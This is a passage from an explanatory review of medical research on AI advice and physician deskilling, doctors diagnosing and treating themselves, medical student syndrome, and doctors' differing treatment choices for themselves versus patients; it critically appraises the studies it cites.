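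In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (July 2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a case to work through. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, used a chatbot freely, and ranked the diagnoses again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most, but some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway, and there was no comparison group that made a second attempt without AI.

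Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose performance stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not tell helpful influence from harmful. It could equally show that students reported accurately whether the AI had changed their minds, since they were asked about its influence, not whether that influence was good. The 26 students who got worse, all of whom had just heard a lecture on the limits of AI, are better evidence of the problem.

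### What a course can teach

Qazi's trial showed that physicians were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of similar format, also in Pakistan, in which nobody had tampered with the LLM's advice. All 60 physicians took the training first. Half then worked through up to six vignettes with an LLM and conventional resources, and the other half used conventional resources only.

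The 58 physicians who finished averaged 71.4% with the LLM and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). They took about ten minutes per case either way. The benefit was much larger than the two points that GPT-4 added in the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, whose physicians had no training.

Everyone in the Pakistani trial took the course, so the trial measures what access to an LLM adds for trained physicians and can't show how much of the difference is due to the training. The American physicians also scored 74% without AI, so they had much less room to improve than physicians who scored 43%. Separating the effects of the course and the LLM would take four groups, one with both, one with each alone, and one with neither.

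Even after training, physicians using the LLM scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone. The possible reasons are the same as those for the similar gap in the American trial.

The trial also affects how to interpret Qazi's result. His physicians scored 73.3% when half of their vignettes came with flawed recommendations. If they would have scored around 43% without AI, then even this mix of advice helped them overall, and the errors only reduced the benefit. This is a guess, because the two trials used different physicians, but it is a reason not to assume that they would have scored higher than 73.3% alone.

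Short courses seem to help people get more out of a model. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents interpreted brain scans better with an LLM after a ten-minute tutorial than before it. They did significantly better with the LLM than with an ordinary internet search only after the tutorial, when nearly all of their queries were specific instructions. Practice may account for part of the gain, but the result fits Goh's suggestion that poor prompting had held back the physicians in his study.

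Telling people that AI makes mistakes does not appear to teach them to catch a wrong answer. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that AI can be wrong did not meaningfully change how medical students used advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The students already gave that advice less weight than people usually give to advice. They would have needed to know more medicine to tell which pieces to reject.

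### Colonoscopy in Poland

If knowledge is the main protection against an AI's errors, it matters whether using AI weakens that knowledge. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. AI programs draw a box around suspicious growths as the camera passes.

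*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

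| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that it "points to a genuine change in behavior". But much else changed that winter, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of AI.

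The patients differed between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and older patients have more adenomas, but the age difference can't explain much of the fall by itself. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six. There were also more men in the second period, which should have raised the rate, and the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Unrecorded differences are harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, regards differences between the two groups of patients as a major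 concern.

The workload also changed. The centres performed 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors may therefore have paid less attention to each one. The time they spent inspecting the bowel would be the best check, but the study has no data on this. However, the count leaves out screening examinations, which had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown by less than these figures suggest.

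A change of staff is a less likely explanation, because the study included only doctors who worked in both periods. But the fall was uneven among them. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, so about two-thirds of the overall fall came from five people. Centres that started with high rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it explains the fall in the overall average only if the first period was unusually good for the centres as a whole.

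The rate in examinations with AI, 25.3%, was also below the earlier 28.4%, although this difference was not statistically significant. Deskilled doctors might do worse even with AI's help, which would explain the lower rate. But a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern, since it would affect days both with and without AI.

If the deskilling is real, it also casts doubt on some of the evidence for AI. In the second period alone, AI seems to raise the detection rate by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit in the same way, by comparing AI-assisted examinations with unassisted ones by doctors whom AI had already made less careful. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

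Centres that never received AI would have helped to separate these explanations, because a nationwide change would have shown up there too. A large American study included such centres. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. But the study measured detection with the devices available, so it can't show how the same doctors would have done without them.

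### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The outcome was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

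| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a lasting fall of about five points, so the study could have missed a smaller loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because, by the third phase, these doctors were about a year and a half further into the study and should have been improving anyway, which could hide a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

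Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using it. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it had not improved their detection.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. This suggests that detection does not always fall when doctors alternate between working with and without AI, although ordinary learning over the three years could have masked some deskilling.

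*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal that published the Japanese study, offers a more worrying interpretation of the study's data. Doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. This deserves investigation, but invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, so such a large gap could also mean that the rooms without AI had sicker patients. In that case, comparing the rooms can't reliably show either benefit or harm from AI.

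Sánchez classes the evidence for lost skill as a "signal" from a single before-and-after study. The review's nine main studies include the Polish study but neither of these two studies. Including them makes the case for lasting deskilling look even weaker, though the Polish result is still a good reason to look for it.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and not using it

"Deskilling" can mean three things. A doctor may no longer be able to find an adenoma that she would have found a year ago. A trainee who learned with the program's boxes on the screen may never have been able to find it. Or a doctor may still be able to find it but search less carefully because she is used to the program searching for her. More practice might help the first doctor, and the trainee would need a different education, but the third doctor still has the skill and doesn't need to relearn it.

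To detect a lost skill, researchers have to measure unaided performance before and after a period with AI, in people who are trying equally hard both times. The Polish study has both measurements but can't show that the doctors tried equally hard, so it can't separate lost skill from unused skill. The paper's phrase, a change in behaviour, fits unused skill at least as well as lost skill. The Norwegian study is a better test of lasting loss, because a doctor who had forgotten how to find polyps would not recover as soon as the program was removed.

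Unused skill is easiest to see when the same person succeeds without AI and fails with it. In a study by Taib and colleagues, for example, breast-screening readers using the program missed cancers they had found without it six weeks earlier, although they had not lost the ability to find them.

| Study | Losing a skill | Never acquiring it | Not using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if a right answer changes |
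| Teng and colleagues | No | No | Only as a difference between groups |
| Hayden and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but without a control group |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | No | No | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Mixed with not using it | No | Mixed with losing it |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, if it lasts | Weakly | No |
| Okumura and colleagues | Mixed with not using it | No | Mixed with losing it |

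None of these studies is a good test of whether trainees fail to acquire a skill. A good test would randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test all of them without it. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes a short version of this experiment, which Anthropic ran with 52 software engineers. Those who completed a coding task with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The evidence in medicine is weaker, and some of it points the other way. Ong and colleagues discuss a survey by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of supervised hospital work. Students who engaged more with AI later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and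 nobody tested whether they could diagnose a patient unaided.

In Rosenbluth's article, Robert Wachter questions whether losing unaided skill matters. Most doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, the way eighteenth-century doctors did, and patients are no worse off. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, answers that AI will need human supervision in the long run because its performance shifts as the world around it changes. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas herself is poorly placed to notice when the program starts to miss them.

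## How doctors misjudge their own illnesses

In the experiments described so far, wrong advice came from a machine or a colleague, but a patient who is a doctor can also give it. Rosvold (2004) comments on such a case in *Doctor, Don't Treat Thyself*, written for AHRQ.

A 50-year-old radiologist came to the emergency department of the hospital where he worked after several days of worsening breathlessness. He had had heart bypass surgery ten years earlier, but he stressed that he had no chest pain and had been free of heart symptoms since the operation. His pulse and breathing were fast, and both lungs crackled. He read his own chest X-ray and declared that it clearly showed pneumonia. It was after midnight, and no other radiologist was in the building. The admitting internist accepted his reading and prescribed antibiotics.

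Several hours later the patient's blood pressure plunged. The internist suspected dehydration or early sepsis and ordered half a litre of saline. When the internist came to the bedside half an hour later, the patient was struggling for breath. His heart stopped, and the team could not restart it. The autopsy found a large heart attack and fluid in the lungs, which builds up when the heart pumps too weakly. Several radiologists who reviewed the X-ray for the hospital reported that it was clearly consistent with such fluid.

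The patient misread the X-ray, and the internist let that reading settle the diagnosis. The internist could have caught the mistake without disputing the X-ray reading, by ordering an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Both are ordinary tests for a breathless man with a history of heart disease. Rosvold's account mentions no ECG, and nobody requested troponin until the patient had collapsed.

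The internist probably gave the reading as much weight as he would give any radiologist's. To use invented numbers, suppose he thought pneumonia and heart failure equally likely, and that a typical radiologist answers "pneumonia" for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those with heart failure. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the answer raises the chance of pneumonia from 50% to 89%. But a radiologist who badly wants his own heart to be healthy might give that answer in 90% of pneumonia cases and 60% of heart failure cases. The ratio is then 1.5, and the chance of pneumonia rises only to 60%, leaving a 40% chance of heart failure, which is far too high to leave untested.

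It is harder to tell whether the radiologist misread the X-ray because it was his own. Rosvold suspects that he was denying, probably subconsciously, that his heart disease had come back. But radiologists misread strangers' X-rays too, and the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight. We would need to know how often he mistook fluid for pneumonia in other people. That rate would be the baseline for comparison, as unaided accuracy is in a trial of AI advice.

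### How a sick doctor gets it wrong

Denial is the usual explanation. Rosvold suggests that doctors who deal with illness every day may come to feel partly immune to it, so they minimise their symptoms, find intellectual explanations for them and seek help late. This is plausible, but it is easy to apply in hindsight to any serious illness a doctor missed. Two cases from I.M. Matters, a magazine of the American College of Physicians, fit it poorly.

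I.M. Matters' *Metacognition and its impact on physician self-diagnosis* (2012) describes the case of Nayan Kothari, a 74-year-old rheumatologist who ran a hospital's department of medicine. After a theme-park ride that spun him at up to 2.4 times the force of gravity, he had an intense headache and could not stand. That night he woke feeling that he was suffocating. He thought at once of heart failure and a clot in the lung, which suggests he was not in denial. But he then tested himself by jogging, and the next day by running uphill on a hotel treadmill for 45 minutes. He felt better and concluded that he was having panic attacks.

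Weeks later his children noticed that he was walking like an old man. He blamed his long-standing spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. They insisted that he see a neurologist, and a scan showed large collections of blood pressing on both sides of his brain. He still asked to delay surgery for two days because he had work to do. The next day he collapsed in a hospital corridor and went straight to the operating room.

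Kothari had anchored on a diagnosis he already had. He taught residents about anchoring, but said afterwards that he "could not avoid it" himself. Other doctors also missed the bleeding. His physician had prescribed a drug for panic, and a psychiatrist had suggested post-traumatic stress disorder. The panic attacks continued after the operation, so he may have been right about those and wrong only about his walk.

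I.M. Matters' *Mindful medicine* describes a 44-year-old physician who studied hepatitis viruses and had recovered from cancer four years before. At a routine check-up he reported Raynaud's phenomenon, in which cold makes the fingers change colour, and attributed it to his chemotherapy. His blood tests showed raised liver enzymes, and he feared he had caught hepatitis in his laboratory. His cholesterol was high too, so he had sent a sample to a colleague who studied blood fats.

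Jeffrey Cohn, a first-year trainee in cancer medicine, noticed that the patient was wearing a heavy wool sweater over a turtleneck and a T-shirt on an 80°F day. The patient's reflexes were slow, and a muscle enzyme that he had ignored was very high. An underactive thyroid explained all of this, including the "liver" enzymes, which can also come from muscle. When Cohn asked about thyroid disease in the family, the patient, whose mother had it, immediately recognized the diagnosis.

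This man had worried about a more frightening disease than the one he had, rather than denying that he was ill. I.M. Matters attributes his mistake to availability, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind most easily. He worked with hepatitis viruses and had been through chemotherapy, so both came to mind easily. A specialist's knowledge can therefore mislead him about his own health even when he has no wish to believe he is well.

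He also gave Cohn a diagnosis, "Raynaud's phenomenon", instead of describing his symptom. He was cold all the time, but his fingers did not change colour. If Cohn had written down the diagnosis without asking more, the record would have lacked the most useful clue. Rosvold warns that a physician being treated for an illness may describe only the symptoms that fit the diagnosis he has already made. The radiologist may have done the same when he insisted that he had no heart symptoms, since breathlessness can be one.

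The illness can also impair the judgement that a doctor needs to recognise it. A severe lack of thyroid hormone slows thinking, and I.M. Matters suggests that this may have happened to the patient, who had been forgetful and unmotivated for six months and whose wife kept asking what was wrong with him. Bleeding around the brain could have affected Kothari's judgement too. Laypeople face the same problem, but they are less likely to be the only ones trying to diagnose their illness.

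These stories show that such errors happen and how they can unfold, but not how often they happen, because a magazine column about faulty reasoning would leave out a doctor who correctly recognised her own appendicitis and went to a surgeon.

### When the patient is a colleague

A physician-patient's mistaken theory does less damage if the treating doctor starts the diagnosis afresh. *Doctors' experiences when treating doctor–patients* (Hutton, Kay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature up to the end of 2022 to find out what makes this difficult. Of the 48 articles found, only 12 reported research, and most of the others were expert opinion.

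Treating doctors worry about missing something in front of an expert and being criticised for it. They may also defer to the patient because they think the patient knows more, as the internist apparently did. Some don't ask about alcohol, drugs, sex or mental health for fear of giving offence, and some skip embarrassing examinations such as a rectal exam. They may explain too little because they assume the patient already knows, while the patient is too embarrassed to ask.

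Anxiety can also lead doctors to order too many tests. In the only quantitative study Hutton and colleagues found, 42% of primary care doctors would order more tests and procedures for a patient who was a doctor. More tests would probably have saved the radiologist. But extra tests also produce false alarms, and they don't replace the question the treating doctor was too polite to ask.

In *Do they think I'm good enough?* (2024), 26 Australian general practitioners (GPs) described treating other doctors. They believed they should treat a doctor like any other patient, but described many ways in which they did not. For some, respecting a colleague meant respecting the colleague's self-diagnosis. One assumed that a doctor would probably describe symptoms accurately. Many felt most anxious when treating other GPs, who could compare each step with what they would have done themselves. Even several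 of the most experienced GPs still feared being judged.

American specialists gave a more reassuring account. For *Evaluation of Standard-of-Care Practices Among Physicians Who Treat Other Physicians*, Avinger, McClary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 physicians. Seventeen agreed that physician-patients could get privileges that other patients usually couldn't, but none reported changing their treatment plans. That may be accurate, since a treatment plan for an established disease leaves less room for deference than a first consultation about breathlessness. But doctors who defer without noticing would also report no change, and the Australian GPs too began by saying that they should treat everyone alike.

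The internist's deference looks a lot like automation bias, except that the advice comes from a person. The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues makes the comparison reasonable, because physicians were about equally accurate whether they believed their advice came from an AI or a radiologist. But the adviser in that experiment was not the patient. Eleven of the 12 research studies in Hutton's review used interviews or focus groups, which can't show how often a treating doctor gives up a correct diagnosis for a physician-patient's wrong one. An experiment could measure this by giving doctors the same vignette with the same wrong self-diagnosis and varying only whether the patient is a doctor.

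A physician can also weaken the second opinion by choosing the wrong doctor to give it. Hutton and colleagues describe an early study by Bynder, who found that doctors could bear becoming patients more easily when the treating doctor's status was equal to or lower than their own. Bynder concluded that they would rather give up some quality of care than some social rank.

Many doctors ask a colleague in the corridor instead of making a proper appointment. Rosvold explains that this is risky because the sick doctor may leave things out when time is short or the subject is embarrassing. The colleague can't do a proper examination there and may not feel responsible for what happens next. Both can walk away believing that the patient has had a second opinion, when the colleague has only reacted to the patient's own summary.

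### Self-doctoring without noticing it

Self-doctoring is when physicians diagnose, investigate or treat their own illnesses. They can find it hard to recognise when they are doing it. In *Self-doctoring*, Fromme, Hebert and Carrese (2004) spent about an hour and a half interviewing each of 23 physicians who had been treated for cancer. Only one recommended self-doctoring, but almost all could describe times when they had done it.

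One man said he did not think he had ever acted as his own doctor. When the interviewer asked how he got his PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer, he said he just went down and had his blood taken himself. He agreed that this was, to some degree, being his own doctor, but only when the interviewer asked him directly. Others had looked up their own bad news on the hospital computer at a weekend, or had called their physician "with a diagnosis, not a problem". None of this needs a prescription, so a survey with questions only about drugs would miss it.

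Fromme and colleagues place the participants on a continuum between acting as a physician and acting as a patient. One internist, near the physician end, felt a lump in his abdomen. He watched it for about a week, ordered his own blood tests, asked a partner in his practice to feel it, and arranged his own CT scan, which showed a mass near the appendix. He then went straight to a surgeon. Apart from the week of waiting, an ordinary patient might well have taken longer to reach a surgeon.

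A paediatric specialist with lymphoma had put off showing anyone the swollen glands in her neck because she "knew what cancer felt like". Another physician, whose cancer had spread, developed fevers and decided the tumour was causing them. She took an anti-inflammatory drug and the fever was gone by morning. She admitted there was a small chance she had an abscess, but was glad to avoid the tests her own doctor would have felt obliged to order.

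Trusting other doctors could also go wrong. One man wanted to be a good patient, so he did not question the use of a needle biopsy, which a pathologist later told him was a foolish way to look for lymphoma. He learned he had Hodgkin's disease 18 months after that first biopsy. By contrast, a woman whose gynaecologist told her not to worry about a breast lump thought the reassurance made no medical sense. She went to a surgeon, and the lump was cancer.

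This is the best evidence against a simple rule that doctors should forget their training when they fall ill. The woman with the breast lump used her knowledge to get a second opinion, while the woman with swollen glands used hers as a reason not to consult anyone. Medical knowledge seems most dangerous when it leads doctors to think they don't need anyone else to examine them.

The interviews can't show which kind of outcome is more common. All the participants came through one institution, and there was no comparison group of patients who were not doctors. Fromme and colleagues also note that their sample leaned towards survivors. Unlike case reports, which overrepresent disasters, the interviews probably underrepresent them, because a doctor who died of a missed diagnosis could not take part.

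### How common self-treatment is

Surveys consistently show that self-treatment is common, though they measure different things. Fromme and colleagues cite studies in which between 42% and 82% of physicians treated themselves in some way. In Norway, *Self-prescribing among young Norwegian doctors* (2005) followed a national sample for nine years and found that most had prescribed for themselves in the previous year, mainly antibiotics, contraceptives, painkillers and sleeping pills. Doctors who had self-prescribed as interns were more likely to be doing so nine years later.

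Many doctors still medicate themselves. Cotobal-Calvo, Mata-Pérez and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Medication Practice and Associated Factors Among Health Professionals in Spain* that 59.4% of 438 health professionals did so, although nurses made up the largest group. *Self-medication with proton pump inhibitors among physicians in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) found that more than half of the physicians surveyed had taken these acid-suppressing drugs without consulting anyone.

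The share of doctors who have a personal physician varies widely by country. Rosvold (2004) reports that one in three American physicians had none. In Britain, where everyone is supposed to register with a GP, up to 99% of doctors had one, but many registered with a friend or a partner in their own practice. A Spanish survey cited in *Self-Reported Study Analyzing Physicians' Personal Compliance with Health Prevention Guidelines* found that 49% of doctors had no family doctor, and only 48% of those who had one said they followed that doctor's advice.

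Unlike those figures, *Primary Care Physician Use and Frequency of Visits Among Physicians in Ontario* (2022) shows how doctors differ from other people. It compared 19,581 Canadian physicians with 97,905 matched people who were not physicians, and found that the physicians were less likely to be enrolled with a primary care physician and made fewer visits. Discomfort may be part of the reason. Hutton and colleagues cite a 2019 Australian survey in which 41% of GPs had delayed seeking care in the past two years, and 28% of those said they felt uncomfortable going to another GP.

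However, a doctor who treats herself may have judged her illness correctly. If she takes an acid-suppressing drug for heartburn, she may be doing exactly what her GP would have advised, and she may have skipped the visit because she didn't need it. *Doctors' personal health care choices* (2008), a survey from Hong Kong, points out that patients with some chronic illnesses do better when they manage part of their own care together with their doctor. This might justify physicians in doing the same, as long as another doctor stays involved.

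To find out whether doctors diagnose themselves badly, researchers would have to record doctors' self-diagnoses before anyone else gave an opinion and compare them with the final diagnoses. They would also need to know how accurately the same doctors diagnose similar patients. Little work of this kind exists even for the general public. For their systematic review, *Accuracy of self-diagnosis in conditions commonly managed in primary care*, McLellan, Heneghan and colleagues (2023) screened 5,047 records and found only 18 suitable studies, which covered only vaginal infections, common skin conditions and HIV.

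Accuracy varied widely with the condition and the test. People who used an HIV self-test correctly identified 92.8% of infections, whereas women who used a kit for vaginal yeast infections identified only 18%. These results come from adults in general, mostly using a test kit or questionnaire, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how well a radiologist reads his own X-ray. Better comparisons between doctors and other patients come from choice experiments and medical records, including the stage at which doctors' cancers are found.

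### Too much alarm

People in medical schools have said for decades that students make the opposite error and start to fear that they have the diseases they learn about. In *Medical Student Syndrome*, Szczurek, Furgał and colleagues (2021) trace the claim that this affects 70% to 80% of medical students to two studies from the 1960s, with 77 and 33 participants.

Researchers in Poland tested the belief that medical students are especially prone to imagining they are ill by comparing 313 medical students with 293 students of other subjects. The two groups feared illness about equally, with average scores of 12.52 and 12.28. The medical students scored slightly lower on hypochondriacal behaviour. The exact scores deserve little weight because the researchers wrote their own questionnaire and recruited through Facebook groups during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they found no sign that imagined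 illness was more common among medical students.

Forty-seven per cent of the medical students agreed that they noticed symptoms of diseases they had encountered in clinical classes. There is no comparison figure for other students, because they did not attend those classes. The medical students' answers suggest that availability may affect them much as it affected the hepatitis researcher, by bringing particular diseases to mind without making the students more fearful overall.

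Results from elsewhere mostly agree. *Medical student syndrome* (Waterman and Weinman, 2014) found no evidence that medical students consult doctors about imagined illness more than other students do. *Health anxiety during a global pandemic* (2024) found no significant difference in total health anxiety between medical and other students in Iran, although the medical students worried more about the consequences of disease.

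By contrast, *Medical student syndrome*, an Egyptian study by Sherif, Tawfeeq and colleagues (2023), reports significantly more fear of illness among medical students, but the averages it gives are 14.14 and 0.11. The second number looks like a misprint, so we can't judge the size of the difference. *Prevalence of Illness Anxiety Disorder and Its Relation to Anxiety* (2026) lists rates of health anxiety from 9.3% among medical students in the United Arab Emirates to 28% among health science students in China. These rates can't show that medical training causes the anxiety unless researchers compare them with rates among other students in the same country.

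Belief in medical students' disease may do more harm than the syndrome itself. Waterman and Weinman warn that doctors who expect medical students to imagine illness may examine them carelessly. *When Med Students Get Medical Students' Disease*, by Lerner, describes a student whose symptoms turned out to come from colon cancer. These studies concern students, though. A practising doctor who knows what a rare disease looks like at its worst might still be more easily alarmed than a layperson.

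### Safeguards for both doctors

Professional bodies generally discourage self-treatment. According to *Self-Medication as a Global Health Concern* (2025), Britain's General Medical Council recommends that doctors avoid treating themselves as far as possible, and the AMA warns in its code of ethics that they may lose their objectivity. According to the Hong Kong survey, the General Medical Council has also accepted that it makes sense for doctors to treat their own minor ailments.

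Rosvold offers a checklist to help sick doctors decide whether to make a formal appointment. Rosvold recommends one if any of these applies: they are uncertain about the symptoms, secretly fear serious illness, explain the symptoms away, need tests, need prescription drugs, need to discuss the case with another physician, or have a worried spouse or friends. Doctors may have lost the insight needed to recognize that they are explaining symptoms away, but they can notice that family or friends are worried without it. That item would have caught both cases from I.M. Matters, in which a wife and two children noticed the problem before the physician did.

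Fromme and colleagues also want doctors to ask whether they have moved too far towards the patient's role. A doctor who keeps quiet to avoid giving offence, or who isn't getting the standard of care she would expect for her own patients, should use her training and speak up.

The radiologist did go to the hospital, so a checklist of this sort would not have saved him. He needed a treating doctor who took charge. Rosvold advises doctors who treat colleagues to settle confidentiality and the terms of the relationship early, to examine the patient thoroughly in a formal setting, and to ask about self-diagnosis and self-treatment. They should explain the plan in full, without assuming the patient knows it. If a colleague asks for a consultation in the corridor, they should offer a proper appointment rather than refuse to help. Doctors who feel too anxious about treating colleagues should not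 take them on. In Norway, the medical association has trained a group of GPs specifically to look after other physicians.

Physicians Postgraduate Press adds that the treating doctor should say openly that the colleague is now a patient. It also advises separating useful medical knowledge from self-management that delays a diagnosis. In practice, the internist could have thanked the radiologist for his opinion, ordered the heart tests anyway, and asked someone else to read the X-ray as soon as possible.

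Hutton and colleagues found 18 articles with advice on treating doctors, and all but one based it on expert opinion. Most of the advice amounts to treating the doctor like any other patient. The Australian GPs agreed with this rule but found it hard to follow, partly because their doctor-patients could order their own tests, write their own prescriptions and refer themselves to specialists without telling anyone. Some doctors avoid this problem by not mentioning their profession when they are ill. Most of the GPs could understand why, but one said it would be awkward to learn at the end of a consultation that the patient was a haematologist, because knowing earlier would probably have changed how they talked.

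## Whether doctors choose differently for themselves than for patients

The radiologist who read his own X-ray as pneumonia might have made the same mistake with a stranger's. To find out whether being the patient changes a doctor's decision, researchers have to keep the case the same and change only the doctor's role. They can give physicians the same vignette and options, and randomly assign half to choose for themselves and half to advise a patient. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the role is the likely cause.

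### Two choices between death and disability

In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) used this design with two random samples of American primary care physicians. They sent a colon cancer vignette to 500 physicians, of whom 242 (48%) replied, and a bird flu vignette to 1,600, of whom 698 (44%) replied.

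The cancer vignette offered two operations, and both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died within two years. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication: a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag), chronic diarrhoea, intermittent bowel blockage, or a wound infection.

In the flu vignette, 10% of infected people died and 30% went to hospital. An experimental treatment halved both figures but killed 1% of patients and permanently paralysed 4%, usually in the legs (*Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients*, The Hospitalist).

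| Option | Recover fully, per 100 | Survive with a complication | Die | Chose it for themselves | Recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, operation with complications | 80 | 4 | 16 | 62.2% | 75.5% |
| Cancer, operation without complications | 80 | 0 | 20 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Flu, treatment | 90 | 4 | 6 | 37.1% | 51.5% |
| Flu, no treatment | 90 | 0 | 10 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

In both vignettes, physicians were more likely to choose the option with more deaths and fewer complications for themselves than to recommend it to a patient, by 13 percentage points for cancer and 14 for flu. Healio's *Survey* (2011) reports that after adjustment for age, sex, type of practice and similar factors, physicians making a recommendation had 0.55 times the odds of picking that option in each vignette. The cancer result barely reached statistical significance (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.99),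 while the evidence for flu is stronger (0.41 to 0.75).

More than half of the physicians in each sample didn't reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to what American physicians in general would choose. The low response rate is less of a problem for the comparison between roles, unless the role affected who replied. For example, physicians might be more likely to throw away a survey that asks them to imagine having cancer themselves.

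### Surgeons, GPs and a case in the other direction

*Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* (2015) found a smaller gap. Of the 790 surgeons invited, 254 (32%) reviewed 21 invented cases of hand, wrist and arm problems for which surgery was optional. Half imagined having the problem themselves, and half advised a patient of their own age and sex. Surgeons recommended surgery for patients in 44.2% of cases and chose it for themselves in 38.5%, a difference of about one case in 21.

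Matching the patient's age and sex was useful because a surgeon who pictured a frailer patient would have had a medical reason to answer differently. The difference between roles was small compared with the differences among surgeons. Within each role, the share of cases in which a surgeon favoured surgery had a standard deviation of 14 to 15 percentage points, so a patient's treatment may depend more on which surgeon she sees than on whether the surgeon imagines being the patient. Surgeons were slightly more confident when choosing for themselves than for patients (7.9 against 7.5 on a ten-point scale).

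In *On defensive decision making*, Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2012) asked 80 GPs in Spain and 80 of their patients to choose between risky and conservative treatments. The doctors chose much more conservative treatments for their patients than for themselves. Doctors who had to predict the patients' choices correctly expected them to prefer the riskier treatments, so the difference wasn't simply a mistake about what patients wanted.

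The gap doesn't always run this way. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of physicians would have accepted an intensive drug treatment with a 1% chance of benefit for themselves, but only 3% would have recommended it. Healthy members of the public were more likely to recommend it (21%) than to accept it themselves (10%). The physicians' percentages are so low that the difference between them may reflect only a few people's answers.

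*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants. In the 11 studies of medical decisions, people took less risk for others than for themselves, a small effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. This agrees with the results from Spain and with Ubel's. But the paper included only studies in which one person decided for another, not studies of advice, so the finding may not apply when a doctor recommends an operation knowing that the patient can refuse it.

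### Why the role might matter

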